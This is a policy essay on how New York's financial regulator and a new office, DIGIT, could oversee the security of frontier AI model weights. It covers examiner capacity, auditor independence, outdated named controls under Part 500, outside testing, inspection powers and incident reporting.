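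The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees fish, had a different problem. Its inspectors visited each processor about once a year and examined one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so they could only read paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors' plans still didn't comply with it.

DIGIT could easily repeat the USDA's experience. DFS examiners know how to review log-ins, backups and vendor contracts, and with some training they could probably check the basic controls at an AI company. They are much less likely to be able to judge whether the isolation between two groups of AI chips would survive a skilled attack. DIGIT's first full-time employee, a deputy director, has worked in AI security, but one person can't examine five of the most complicated computing operations in the world. State salaries will make it hard to hire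 more people with that experience.

DIGIT can partly work around this by hiring outside specialists for particular questions and charging developers for its costs. It can also vary how often it inspects depending on what it is checking. Coglianese and Lazer point out that occasional inspections are enough for expensive equipment, which a firm is unlikely to remove afterwards, but that routine behavior may need almost constant observation. An annual visit could therefore confirm that a developer has built an isolated network, but examiners would need regular access to log-in records to find out whether engineers share passwords when they are in a hurry.

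Private auditors could add capacity, but they have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. The regulator then has to supervise the auditors as well as the developers. Under the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office would have reported every year on whether the bill's licensed verifiers were independent of the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. It would be better for DIGIT to choose the testers itself and bill the developer.

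If DIGIT can't get capable examiners by any of these means, the hybrid rule loses most of its advantage. The planning requirement would produce long documents that nobody could evaluate, and only the named controls would do much for security.

### Named controls go out of date

Part 500 still allows codes sent by text message, although few security specialists would recommend them for protecting model weights. AI developers may replace most of their infrastructure in the time it takes DFS to amend a rule.

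This argument is stronger against fixed mandates than against a hybrid rule. Under a hybrid, the developer still has to assess and respond to new threats while the regulator works on an amendment. DFS can also send letters in the meantime. In its May 2026 letters, DFS told firms to evaluate whether their existing programs were still adequate, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI*.

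The FDA has a similar system for food. It publishes detailed, nonbinding suggestions, and a processor may use a different method if it can show scientifically that the method is as good. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may treat such advice as compulsory anyway, which would remove the flexibility the rule was supposed to provide. This has already happened to some extent with DFS's letters.

Old controls also usually remain useful. Multi-factor authentication is as necessary now as it was in 2017, even though some versions of it have become weak. An outdated list does harm mainly when a company treats it as complete, or when it requires something that has become dangerous, such as extra backup copies of model weights. DFS could limit both problems by reviewing the list every two years and letting developers propose substitutes in between. DFS would still have to take public comments on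 changes to binding rules, as Khan points out in discussing how AI regulators could adapt. The comment process slows the regulator down, but it also makes it harder for the best-informed company to get the rules changed in private.

### What New York would have to add

Part 500 already provides most of the administrative structure New York would need, including the CISO, the yearly risk assessment, the signed filing, and the procedure for approving substitutes.

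Four important parts are missing or inadequate for model weights:

- **A stated level of protection.** Part 500 tells a firm to protect its information but never says against whom. The legislature, or DFS with its authority, would have to name the attackers that a developer's security must stop.
- **Outside testing.** Part 500 lets a firm test and audit itself. Developers should have to admit testers chosen by DIGIT, at least once a year and before they start using a much more capable model.
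- **Power to examine.** Most AI developers need no DFS license, so a new law would have to let DIGIT enter their premises, interview staff and read unredacted plans. It should probably also let DIGIT reject a plan.
- **A different incident trigger.** Developers should have to report unauthorized copying of frontier weights even if it has hurt nobody.

Larger penalties would be the next priority. Without them, a developer could still find it cheaper to break the rule than to follow it.

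The outside testing and the power to examine matter most, because with both a regulator could discover that a developer's plan was inadequate even if the rule described the required level of protection badly. With neither, the regulator would have to take the developer's word that the plan was adequate, however well the legislature had drafted the rest of the rule.

### When another design would be better

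Schuett and colleagues list three conditions that would favor more specific rules: adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can write them down, people outside the developers can improve those measures about as well as the developers can, and companies badly need legal certainty. The first condition already holds for basic security. A rule could require physical security keys and an up-to-date list of every copy of the weights, with no substitutes allowed, because there is little doubt that these measures help.

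The third condition matters less at present because the leading developers are rich enough to cope with some uncertainty about what a regulator will accept. It would matter more if New York extended the rule to dozens of smaller companies, which would struggle to pay for a long argument with DIGIT over whether their plans were good enough.

Oversight should also depend on a developer's record. Coglianese and Crum suggest stricter oversight for AI systems that have caused trouble, including more frequent monitoring and government approval of the company's plan. New York could apply the same idea to companies. A developer that had repeatedly failed to follow its own plan would have to adopt some controls that DIGIT specified, rather than choosing all of them itself.

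Disclosure makes more sense when theft would do little extra harm, such as when anyone can already download an equally capable model. It also makes sense when people can use the information to protect themselves, as they can after a data breach, or when a regulator knows too little to require specific measures.

New York is partly in that last position now. DIGIT is new, and it probably lacks the legal authority to impose security controls. From January 2027, though, it will be able to compare the security practices in every large developer's published framework. If all the developers say they encrypt stored weights and review access every few months, New York could require both with little risk of getting it wrong.
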